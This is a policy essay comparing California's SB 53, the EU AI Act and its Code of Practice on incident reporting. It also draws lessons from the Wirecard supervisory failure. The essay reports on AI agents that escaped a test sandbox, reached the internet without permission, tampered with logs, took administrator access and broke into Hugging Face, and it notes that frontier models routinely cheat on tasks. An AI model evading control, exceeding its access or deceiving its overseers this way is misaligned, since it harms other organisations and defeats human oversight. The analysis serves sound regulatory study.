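Legislators can choose among several rules for when a developer must report. A *harm trigger* requires a report after people have been hurt or property damaged. A *capability trigger* requires one when a model proves able to do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, regardless of how it has used that ability. A *control trigger* requires one when a model escapes limits that its developer set, even if no harm follows. *Periodic reporting* requires reports at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened.

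California's deception category is essentially a control trigger that also requires deception and catastrophic risk. Without those two requirements, OpenAI would have had something to report weeks earlier.

| Trigger | Would the incident have met it? | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, at the level in state law | No | None |
| Capability | Yes, if the threshold covered exploiting unknown flaws | 26 June, when agents used one to gain administrator access, or earlier |
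| Control lost | Yes | 26 May, when agents reached the internet without permission |
| Periodic | Only if the developer had assessed the risk and mentioned the events | The next scheduled summary |

A rule that requires reports when harm occurs is the easiest to apply, but the reports arrive late and add little. Arnold and Llerena point out that the government and the public will already know about an event that kills dozens of people. A lower threshold, such as any intrusion into another company's systems, would have covered July's events, but OpenAI could not have reported the intrusion during the week it took to connect it to its own models.

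A capability trigger can require a report before anything goes wrong. SB 53 already requires large developers to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. OpenAI's research model was not for release, so OpenAI would never have had to publish a summary for it. But capability reports will become less informative once most new models can exploit unknown flaws, and such a report would not have revealed that agents were running uncontrolled in OpenAI's network.

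A control trigger would have given the earliest warning of this incident, but how early would have depended heavily on the deadline. Suppose the law had required developers to report any serious loss of control, and OpenAI's clock had started only on 5 July, when it discovered the administrator-level compromise. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. California's 15-day limit would have run until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Even the faster report would have helped only if an official had read it promptly and asked why OpenAI had resumed testing.

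A reporting rule triggered by any loss of control would cover too many incidents, because small losses of control are common. OpenAI found that its agents increasingly probed their surroundings during training, often because a task was broken or a tool was missing. In one case, an agent that needed to set the time on a social media post had no button for it, so it gave itself full control of the machine. The agent exceeded its limits, but few officials would want a separate report on every such case. A workable rule would need a threshold for reporting, perhaps that the agent gained access to an outside network or to administrator credentials.

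Periodic reporting, which all three states already use to some extent, avoids the need to classify each event. Large developers must send officials a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, though California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule. A summary covering April to June could have described the message board and the unauthorized internet access, but only if OpenAI had assessed them as part of a catastrophic risk. The people responsible for incident response had not yet grasped their importance. Quarterly summaries are also too slow for an intrusion that lasts three days. They suit slower developments, such as the rise in cheating that OpenAI later found across its training runs.

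### A report that depends on its own findings

A developer can explain why an incident qualifies under the deception category only if it already knows that its model used deception and that the incident demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that this is circular, because the report is supposed to help establish those facts.

The July incident supports them. OpenAI learned much of what it now knows about its models' conduct by later reviewing their written reasoning across millions of training and test runs. On 20 July its staff knew that agents had escaped and had probably attacked another company, but they could hardly have known how common the log tampering was or whom it was meant to fool. A company acting in good faith might have waited for those answers before deciding whether it had "discovered" a critical safety incident.

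The laws ease the problem a little because all three states let a developer amend an incomplete first report, and Illinois requires only a reasonable belief. But the developer must still form a belief about catastrophic risk, and informed lawyers can disagree about that risk even when they have the full technical report.

Any threshold needs some judgement, but the law would be much less circular if it relied on facts that staff can check at the time. On 26 May, for example, someone at OpenAI could have said whether an agent had reached the internet without permission. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar change. They would keep deception and loss of control as grounds for a report without requiring either, so a developer could not stay silent merely because one of them was hard to prove.

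A wrong decision not to report is also hard for anyone else to catch, because the Office of Emergency Services receives nothing to review when a company decides that an incident does not qualify. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held it, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

### The case for narrow triggers

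Officials have good reasons not to want a report of every odd event in a laboratory. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and OpenAI says that all current frontier models cheat in some form, mostly by looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of a file. A state office that received a notice every time a model cheated would soon stop reading the notices closely. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let short notices cover a wide range of events and require detailed disclosure only for the worst ones. They would also let an agency revise the list of reportable events by regulation, so that it could drop those that no longer provide useful information.

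Reporting also takes time while a company is busy responding to an incident. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. But California requires a date, reasons and a short statement, which a lawyer could write without taking an engineer away from the response. The time needed is a stronger objection to the details Arnold and Llerena would like to add, such as how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, and whether similar incidents had happened before. They propose a minimal notice at first and a full report once the emergency is over, with clear rules to protect trade secrets.

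The risk that reporting rules will discourage testing is harder to dismiss. OpenAI discovered what its models could do because it tested them with the safeguards off. If every alarming result creates a legal record, a company can reduce its legal risk by testing less or less rigorously. This is a sensible reason to exclude evaluations designed to provoke deception from reporting requirements. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid reports by skipping assessments, and would let companies submit some findings anonymously and in aggregate.

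Minimum testing requirements would be a much larger step than a reporting rule, because SB 53 largely lets developers decide how to assess their own models. Anonymous reports would keep companies willing to test, and they make sense for patterns such as routine cheating. But they would defeat much of the purpose of reporting an attack on another company, because officials could not use them to warn the victim or question the developer.

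Voluntary disclosure carries a similar penalty. OpenAI told the public what had happened and then faced a state investigation and a lawsuit, which other developers will have noticed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, so publicity evidently doesn't deter every developer from disclosing. Yet according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to an incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May. The public can't tell how many other incidents have gone undisclosed.

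### Proposals to widen the categories

The disagreement is largely about what incident reports are for. If they are meant to get help in an emergency, a high threshold is reasonable. But Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence, so that legislators don't have to choose between regulating early on guesswork and waiting until after a disaster. Near misses are the most valuable reports for gathering evidence, and the present categories exclude most of them. The legislature's findings in SB 53 include both aims. They also describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI systems "post-deployment", which may explain why the categories fit an unreleased model so poorly.

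Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. This would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. It would also include model theft and loss of control, even where no harm follows. The July incident would qualify in several of these categories. But "unexpected" is a vague word for a statute, and a company could always say it had expected the behaviour, so the proposal depends on an agency with the power and expertise to write more precise rules.

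State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits. These might have been more useful here, because an auditor could have asked about the May warnings without waiting for OpenAI to classify them.

OpenAI's leadership opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past an outside party's security and expose that party's confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

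This clearly improves on the deception category in one respect, because nobody would have to decide whether a model had deceived anyone or brought a catastrophe closer. It plainly covers the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the takeover of OpenAI's package service in late June, when the agents were inside the company's own systems. OpenAI addresses those systems separately, by asking for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The passage Engadget quotes also calls for monitoring, which would help a developer notice an incident, but it does not mention a duty to tell the state.

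Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review only three definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must recommend whether to change which companies the law covers, but it doesn't have to review which incidents those companies must report.

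## Voluntary codes backed by EU law

California wrote its reporting categories into the statute, so only the legislature can widen them. For online platforms and AI, the European Union instead sets broad duties in law and uses voluntary codes to describe in detail one accepted way to meet them. A company that doesn't sign a code still has to meet these duties and must show in some other way that it complies.

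Voluntary codes backed by EU law are a form of co-regulation. They work only if companies expect more trouble from staying out of the code than from signing it. Online platforms were the first companies to test this.

### The disinformation code from 2018 to 2025

The EU's disinformation code came years before the law. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. They promised, among other things, to make political advertising more transparent, act against fake accounts and help researchers get data. The European Commission could criticise their reports in public and threaten to propose legislation, and it did both. Its 2020 assessment found that the platforms applied the code unevenly and supplied too little comparable data to measure the results.

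The revised code of June 2022 was much more detailed, with 44 commitments and 128 measures. Each of its 34 signatories chose the commitments it considered relevant to its services, so companies could sign in part from the start. By then EU lawmakers had agreed on the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate. Those duties did not apply until late August 2023.

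Twitter left the code in May 2023, three months before that date. The Commission had recently criticised Twitter's first report under the revised code for containing too little data. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that Twitter could not escape its obligations because fighting disinformation would soon be a legal duty, but he could not penalise the company for withdrawing.

In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the code as a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July. Signing remained voluntary. The main change was that the largest platforms' annual independent audits now had to cover the commitments each platform had signed. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Act only lets the Commission and the board "invite" them to take action. According to its preamble, the Commission may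 count an unexplained refusal to join against a platform when deciding whether the platform has broken the Act, and signing doesn't by itself prove compliance.

| Date | Legal position | What the Commission could do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Voluntary code with no platform law behind it | Criticise signatories and propose legislation |
| June 2022 | Revised code; lawmakers have agreed on the Digital Services Act | The same, while pointing to the coming duties |
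| May 2023 | Twitter leaves; the Act's main duties are three months away | Nothing about the withdrawal itself |
| Late August 2023 | Voluntary code alongside binding duties for the largest platforms | Investigate breaches of the Act and fine up to 6 percent of turnover |
| July 2025 | Code of conduct under the Act | The same, with audits of signed commitments as extra evidence |

Some platforms reacted to the code's new status by committing to fewer of its measures. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, and that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments before the change took effect. Google said such fact-checks did not suit its services, so the audits may not have caused the decision. Still, a company that can choose its commitments has an obvious reason to drop the awkward ones if an auditor will check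 them.

### What the Commission fined X for

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Lawfare notes that none of these early cases produced a fine in the first year, but argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission use its powers.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts it had verified, its public archive of advertisements did not meet the legal requirements, and it obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. The fine was for breaching the Act, so X would have been equally liable if it had stayed in the disinformation code, which also has commitments on advertising archives and researchers' access. When the Commission announced the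 fine, it was still investigating how well X countered the manipulation of information, which was the question closest to the code.

The Commission thus got its first result on duties that the Act itself spells out, such as what an advertising archive must contain. Enforcing the broader duty to reduce systemic risks, where a regulator most needs a code to fill in the detail, was taking longer. One case can't show that this will always happen, but most of the AI Act's duties on developers are also broad.

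### The AI Act's reporting duty and the code behind it

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. For each incident, the provider must send the AI Office relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

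A *serious incident* is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is far lower than California's. One death is enough, property damage need not approach a billion dollars, and nobody has to decide whether a model deceived its developer. But DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to build a reporting process.

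The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes the duty more precise. Its safety and security chapter sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

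Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code also covers near misses, which the AI Act never mentions. A near miss can require a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update the report it has filed on a model, but it doesn't require an incident report, so the AI Office may learn of it late and indirectly. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to argue that a doubtful event falls below the threshold.

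### Refusing, signing in part and leaving

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

A company outside the Code must show "alternative adequate means" of complying with Article 55. Meta therefore has to make its own case on everything, and xAI on the subjects of the two chapters it did not sign. According to Lawfare, signatories can expect more trust from the Commission under its guidelines, while other companies should expect to receive more requests for information and to answer them in more detail. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

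A developer that left the Code would be in the same position as Meta. The Commission could not fine it for leaving, nor could it fine a signatory simply for missing one of the Code's deadlines, because fines are for breaches of the Act. The Code matters as evidence of whether a developer has breached the Act. If a signatory took three weeks to report a cyberattack by its model, it would have broken its promise to report within five days and would struggle to deny "undue delay". A developer that had left could argue that three weeks was reasonable, and the Commission would have to prove otherwise without that promise as evidence.

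A company that expects to report late could therefore find it attractive to leave the code, unless the Commission is tougher on companies outside it. There is little evidence yet that it is. In Euractiv's August 2026 article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first formal requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. She did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether signatories received fewer questions. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed, have since received several questions.

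### From a warning to a recall

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of powers over these models, which it exercises through the AI Office. These powers resemble the enforcement pyramid, although the office can also start using them in response to an outside warning.

Under Article 90, that warning can come from a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then use its powers, but the alert doesn't oblige it to. The Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel, most of them academics.

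Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it, according to Euractiv. Lawfare puts the ceiling for this fine at 1 percent of turnover, but Article 101 of the Act sets it at 3 percent, the same as for other breaches by these providers.

If the answers are insufficient, or the panel has sent an alert, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, the strongest of these provisions, the Commission can require the company to comply with its obligations or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it.

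Before using Article 93, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare compares this to EU competition cases, which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour. The process gives the Commission a useful step between asking questions and taking a model off the market, and it can make a company's promise enforceable, which signing the Code does not do.

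The duties started to apply in August 2025, but Tech Policy Press notes that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face break-in happened three weeks before that date.

### Whether OpenAI reported, and whether it had to

OpenAI did file a report on the break-in with the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026), but the filing date is harder to establish. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so the Code's five-day deadline for a cyberattack would have run until 25 July. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In August, JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) said both companies had recently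 informed EU officials of their incidents.

Hennis wrote in early September that neither the Commission nor OpenAI had said when OpenAI's report arrived. Hennis thought the report was about a German-language website that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Euractiv says OpenAI never reported that incident, so Hennis may have confused it with the Hugging Face report. Either way, the public cannot check whether OpenAI met the Code's deadline.

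OpenAI's duty to report is also debatable. Herbosch, who sits on the scientific panel, and Hannes Bastians argue in Lawfare that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. The definition of a serious incident leaves room for doubt here, since nobody was hurt, a site for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure, and a company could deny that copying four private code repositories was "serious harm to property".

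OpenAI would have found that denial awkward because it had signed the Code, which sets a specific deadline for reporting cyberattacks. A developer that had not signed could rely on the Act's narrower wording. If the agents had escaped from OpenAI's sandbox but not broken into anything, even a signatory might have had nothing to report, since the definition requires harm. In that case the European rule would not have covered the warnings of May and June, and California's did not cover them either.

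OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly in other cases. Independent security researchers revealed in September that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. If OpenAI's description is right, it may not have had to file one. But OpenAI made that judgement about its own agents, and the AI Office could question the judgement only because outsiders had found the activity.

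In The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained about the Hugging Face break-in that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". OpenAI may still have reported it on time, because the report goes to the AI Office and not to Parliament, and a company with five days to report can publish a blog post on the second day. But his complaint does point to a weakness in the Act's design. The Act requires the company to inform the regulator, but a member of Parliament, or another company whose systems might be next, still depends on what the developer or the Commission chooses to publish.

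### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first formal requests, in late August, were fairly general. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stopped people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

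It then turned to the incidents. Anthropic had disclosed in late July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the demand on 9 October, the day the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. The office had first relied on what the companies chose to send, but it could compel them to send more when that was not enough.

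The European Commission says the panel then contributed questions. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security as a result. The first question matters most because it covers incidents that neither company thought it had to report. A false or incomplete answer would itself be punishable. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission has not announced a qualified alert from the panel.

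By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a finding that either company broke the Act.

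### Whether the Act covers tests

The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during research. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the tests. Bloomberg's sources, however, say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

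OpenAI's unreleased research model is close to what the exemption describes, but OpenAI would have more trouble arguing that the Act did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, its commercial model. The Code also helps the Commission, because signatories agreed to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to activity the Act excludes.

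If the exemption covers an escape during testing, the EU's reporting duty would not apply to some of the most informative incidents, since developers test their most capable models internally first. The AI Office's strongest power, taking a model off the European market, would also be little help against a model that was never for sale. The Office would instead need to show that the escape revealed a failure in how the developer assesses and controls the models it sells, which would take longer and be easier to dispute.

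### A small office with large powers

When the powers took effect, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, The Next Web reported. Fortune (2026) wrote that the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them joined that unit, it would have 74, less than half the 160 that Pour Demain recommended. Five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Lawfare points out that the Commission's enforcers for the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience in competition cases, but still took almost two years to fine X.

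How much this matters depends on which power the office uses. Requests for information take little work, which is probably why the office has relied on them so far. A few officials can write the questions, with the panel's experts helping to choose them, and a large company has to answer in full or risk a fine.

Evaluating a model takes far more people, and they need rare skills. Before August, the office also had trouble getting access to models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI offered access on its own initiative, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model, the Commission could not say whether it would get any. A company that refuses access now risks a fine, so the shortage of qualified evaluators is likely to become the bigger constraint.

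Without evaluations, the office has to trust much of what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and two other organisations object that the most demanding obligations rest on the developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for example on computing use and test results. The Commission has set up confidential channels for employees to report violations, which should help and cost little. But staff have to follow up the reports, and simultaneous formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would probably occupy many of the staff needed for this.

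## Two supervisors relying on each other: Wirecard

The AI Office often has to trust a private body's checks because it has too few staff to repeat them. Germany's supervisors of company accounts had enough staff for their normal work, but they still missed a huge fraud at Wirecard, an electronic payments company that joined the country's main share index in September 2018. On 22 June 2020, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trust accounts probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency. By then, a private panel and a public regulator had both been receiving warnings about its accounts for years.

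The European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to examine how the two bodies had responded. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) covers January 2015 to August 2020 and draws on their files, written answers and video interviews. The criminal case is still open. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, says he was a victim of the fraud, but the trial judges called that claim baseless in September, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January as the expected date of the verdict on him and two co-defendants.

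### How the two tiers worked

The first tier was the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private association of about 15 experienced accountants. It chose listed companies by risk and by rotation and checked whether their accounts followed the rules. Companies took part voluntarily, which FREP considered a strength because a company would speak more openly to fellow professionals who could not punish it. In 15 years and 1,537 examinations, companies refused to cooperate only 33 times.

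BaFin, the public financial regulator, was the second tier. It could compel a company, its employees and its auditors to hand over information, and could enter business premises. But it could use these powers to examine accounts only if one of four conditions applied:

- the company refused to cooperate with FREP
- the company rejected FREP's findings
- BaFin had "substantial doubts" about FREP's result or the way FREP had conducted the examination
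- BaFin was already carrying out its own special examination of the same matter at a bank, insurer or investment company.

BaFin could also ask FREP to open an examination if it had specific signs of a material error. It could not then tell FREP how to proceed or set a deadline, and no authority supervised FREP.

This is close to the enforcement pyramid, and it seems to have worked for honest disagreements. Companies rejected FREP's findings 68 times, and in about 80 percent of those cases BaFin also found an error. But two of the four conditions required the company to resist openly. A company that answered every letter with forged documents would stay in the first tier, where nobody could compel it to do anything.

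### Warnings passed back and forth, 2015 to 2018

FREP was examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts, which it had selected by rotation, when a Financial Times blog began a series in April 2015 questioning the company's accounting. In February 2016 a research outfit called Zatarra accused Wirecard of fraud and money laundering, and the shares fell 22 percent in a day. BaFin responded by investigating whether people betting against the shares had manipulated the market.

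BaFin alerted FREP in spring 2016, sending it a magazine article about the allegations and asking it to put Wirecard in its pool of riskier companies. FREP examined a random 40 percent of that pool each year, so the request could not guarantee an examination. In September a whistleblower wrote to FREP directly. FREP met Wirecard and its auditor, EY, which said it had looked into the fraud allegations. EY had also approved the 2015 accounts, and FREP considered the matter settled. ESMA objected that it explicitly warns enforcers in its guidelines not to treat a clean audit opinion as proof that the accounts carry no risk. FREP closed the examination in December 2016 without finding an error.

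Two months later the German business monthly Manager Magazin published similar allegations. BaFin sent FREP the article the next day and asked whether it changed FREP's assessment. FREP replied that it had already taken the information into account, and BaFin concluded there were no specific signs of an accounting error.

FREP's answer could not have settled the question. Some of the allegations concerned Indian businesses that Wirecard had bought in 2015 for up to €340 million, and FREP had examined the accounts for 2014. With that examination closed, FREP also had no legal basis for demanding information about later years. FREP could have selected the newer accounts, or BaFin could have requested an examination of them. BaFin made no such request, and from 2016 to 2018 FREP did not select Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017.

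BaFin told ESMA that it relied on FREP to analyse press reports about accounting. But FREP's media committee had no procedure for telling BaFin what it found. FREP said it first learned of the Financial Times articles in February 2017, although its own files showed that the whistleblower had sent it links to them five months earlier.

### From BaFin's request to the collapse

On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported forged contracts at Wirecard's Singapore business. This time both bodies reacted within about two weeks. FREP selected the 2018 annual accounts for examination. On 15 February BaFin formally asked FREP to examine the accounts for the first half of 2018, and this request took priority.

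Three days later BaFin banned investors from taking new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against several market participants and two journalists on suspicion of market manipulation. FREP took the ban as a sign that BaFin had good reason to think the allegations were unfounded, but BaFin later said FREP had misunderstood.

In its most serious reports, published between March and May 2019, the newspaper said that three obscure partner companies supplied almost all of Wirecard's profits, and questioned whether much of that business existed. The BaFin team responsible for company accounts did not learn of these articles until October. A whistleblower had sent BaFin a link to one of them in April, but it went to the teams for banking and money laundering. On 30 October, after another article, FREP and BaFin widened the examination to include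 the partner companies.

By then Wirecard had hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate, and FREP decided to wait for the result. This was reasonable in one respect, because KPMG reportedly used 40 people and €10 million over six months, while FREP's whole budget for special examinations in 2018 was €400,000. But FREP did not ask for the terms of KPMG's assignment until mid-December and received them in late January, so for three months it relied on the investigation without having confirmed what it covered.

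KPMG's report appeared on 28 April 2020. KPMG could not establish that the partner companies' transactions were real, and it found inadequate evidence for about €1 billion of payments into trust accounts. FREP spent almost a month analysing the report before it sent Wirecard a long list of questions. BaFin asked FREP for a written progress report, something it had never done during an examination. FREP listed the subjects it was examining and the documents it had received, and BaFin saw no cause for substantial doubts.

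In mid-June EY reported that someone had forged the bank confirmations for the €1.9 billion. BaFin took over on 24 July, a month after the insolvency, and even then it did not use the "substantial doubts" condition. Wirecard had told FREP that it could not comment on the findings. FREP treated this as a rejection, which allowed BaFin to step in.

### What blocked the handoff

FREP and BaFin disagreed about what should happen if a company's top managers were committing fraud. They had discussed fraud at a meeting in October 2015 but left with different ideas of what they had agreed. FREP believed both sides accepted that the system was not designed to investigate suspected crimes. BaFin believed they had agreed only that it was not designed to investigate them fully, so FREP still had to examine the accounts. FREP thought BaFin could take over if it suspected fraud, since BaFin knew how limited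 FREP's powers were. BaFin thought the law gave it no such right, and pointed out that FREP had never suggested that it take over.

BaFin also set a high bar for "substantial doubts", citing legal opinions that reserved them for exceptional cases, or for obvious and gross errors. It had used this condition several times before, but always after FREP had finished its examination. To doubt an examination in progress, BaFin needed to know in some detail what FREP was doing, and the brief updates at their quarterly meetings were not detailed enough. FREP had questioned whether it was obliged to report before an examination ended. The German parliament's research service supported BaFin's view that FREP was obliged to, but only on 2 July 2020, a week after Wirecard filed for insolvency. California's deception category for AI incidents is circular in much the same way.

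Confidentiality rules made this worse. FREP would not share the details of its examinations, and BaFin could not give FREP, a private association, what it learned from supervising banks and markets. Early in 2019 an anonymous source sent BaFin a law firm's preliminary report on the Singapore contracts. BaFin could not forward it without the source's consent, so FREP had to wait until Wirecard itself supplied the report in mid-2019.

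Both bodies had a legal duty to tell prosecutors if an examination made them suspect a crime, but ESMA found that they thought the threshold for reporting was high. FREP feared making a false accusation and went to prosecutors only once it had identified an accounting error. It did so for eight companies between 2006 and 2018. BaFin reported suspected accounting fraud at Wirecard on 18 June 2020, 14 months after its complaint against the journalists. That comparison is imperfect because a different BaFin team, with broader powers to gather evidence, handled market manipulation. ESMA did not analyse whether German law set the threshold as high as the two bodies believed.

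ESMA judged that, given their roles in the two-tier system, both bodies had enough skilled staff and had assigned enough of them to Wirecard. Neither could have paid for a forensic investigation like KPMG's, but more staff in the same roles would still have faced the same confidentiality rules and the same disagreement about fraud.

### What the two bodies replied

FREP rejected the ratings it received, saying hindsight had distorted them. It argued that European rules did not require it to detect fraud and that German law had it rely on companies to tell the truth. Most of the press had treated Wirecard as a star of German financial technology. FREP also noted that, according to a key prosecution witness, Wirecard's managers decided on the fraud only in late 2015. That is a fairly good defence of its work on the 2014 accounts, but it does not explain why FREP left the next three years unexamined.

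BaFin replied that it was right to rely on FREP's review of the press, because the law divided the work between them and BaFin had the smaller budget for it. It said that after FREP's written assurance in 2017, it had neither the specific evidence the law required nor a proportionate reason to request another examination. It also denied that a high threshold for reporting had kept it from going to prosecutors. It said that press articles alone could not support a report, and that it had in any case told prosecutors about the Financial Times allegations in 2019.

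The reviewers argued that BaFin read the articles and KPMG's report itself in 2019 and 2020 and used them to request several examinations, so it could apparently have done something similar in 2017. BaFin considers the two situations incomparable because it had much stronger evidence by 2020. The reviewers admitted that they could not remove hindsight completely, and that a complex international fraud by top managers is very hard for any single organisation to uncover. In *Introductory statement*, Maijoor (2020), ESMA's chair, told the European Parliament that one case could not support overall conclusions about the German system, although it had "stress-tested" that system to some extent.

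### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game that shows how two supervisors can do worse than one. Everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but whoever acts bears the burden, so each would prefer someone else to do it. Diekmann linked the game to "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists' term for people's tendency to feel less obliged to help when others could help too.

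Suppose two watchers see the same danger. If either of them acts, both gain 10, and acting costs 4. A watcher who acts therefore gets 6 for certain. One who holds back gets 10 if the other acts and nothing otherwise. If the other holds back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10(1 − *q*) on average. Neither has a reason to change course when the two options are worth the same:

10(1 − *q*) = 6, so *q* = 0.4

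Each watcher holds back with probability 0.4, so both hold back and the danger goes unanswered 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). A lone watcher gets 6 by acting and nothing by holding back, so it always acts.

With *n* watchers, a cost *c* and a benefit *b*, each holds back with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). Adding watchers makes matters worse:

| Number of watchers | Chance that each holds back | Chance that nobody acts |
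|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

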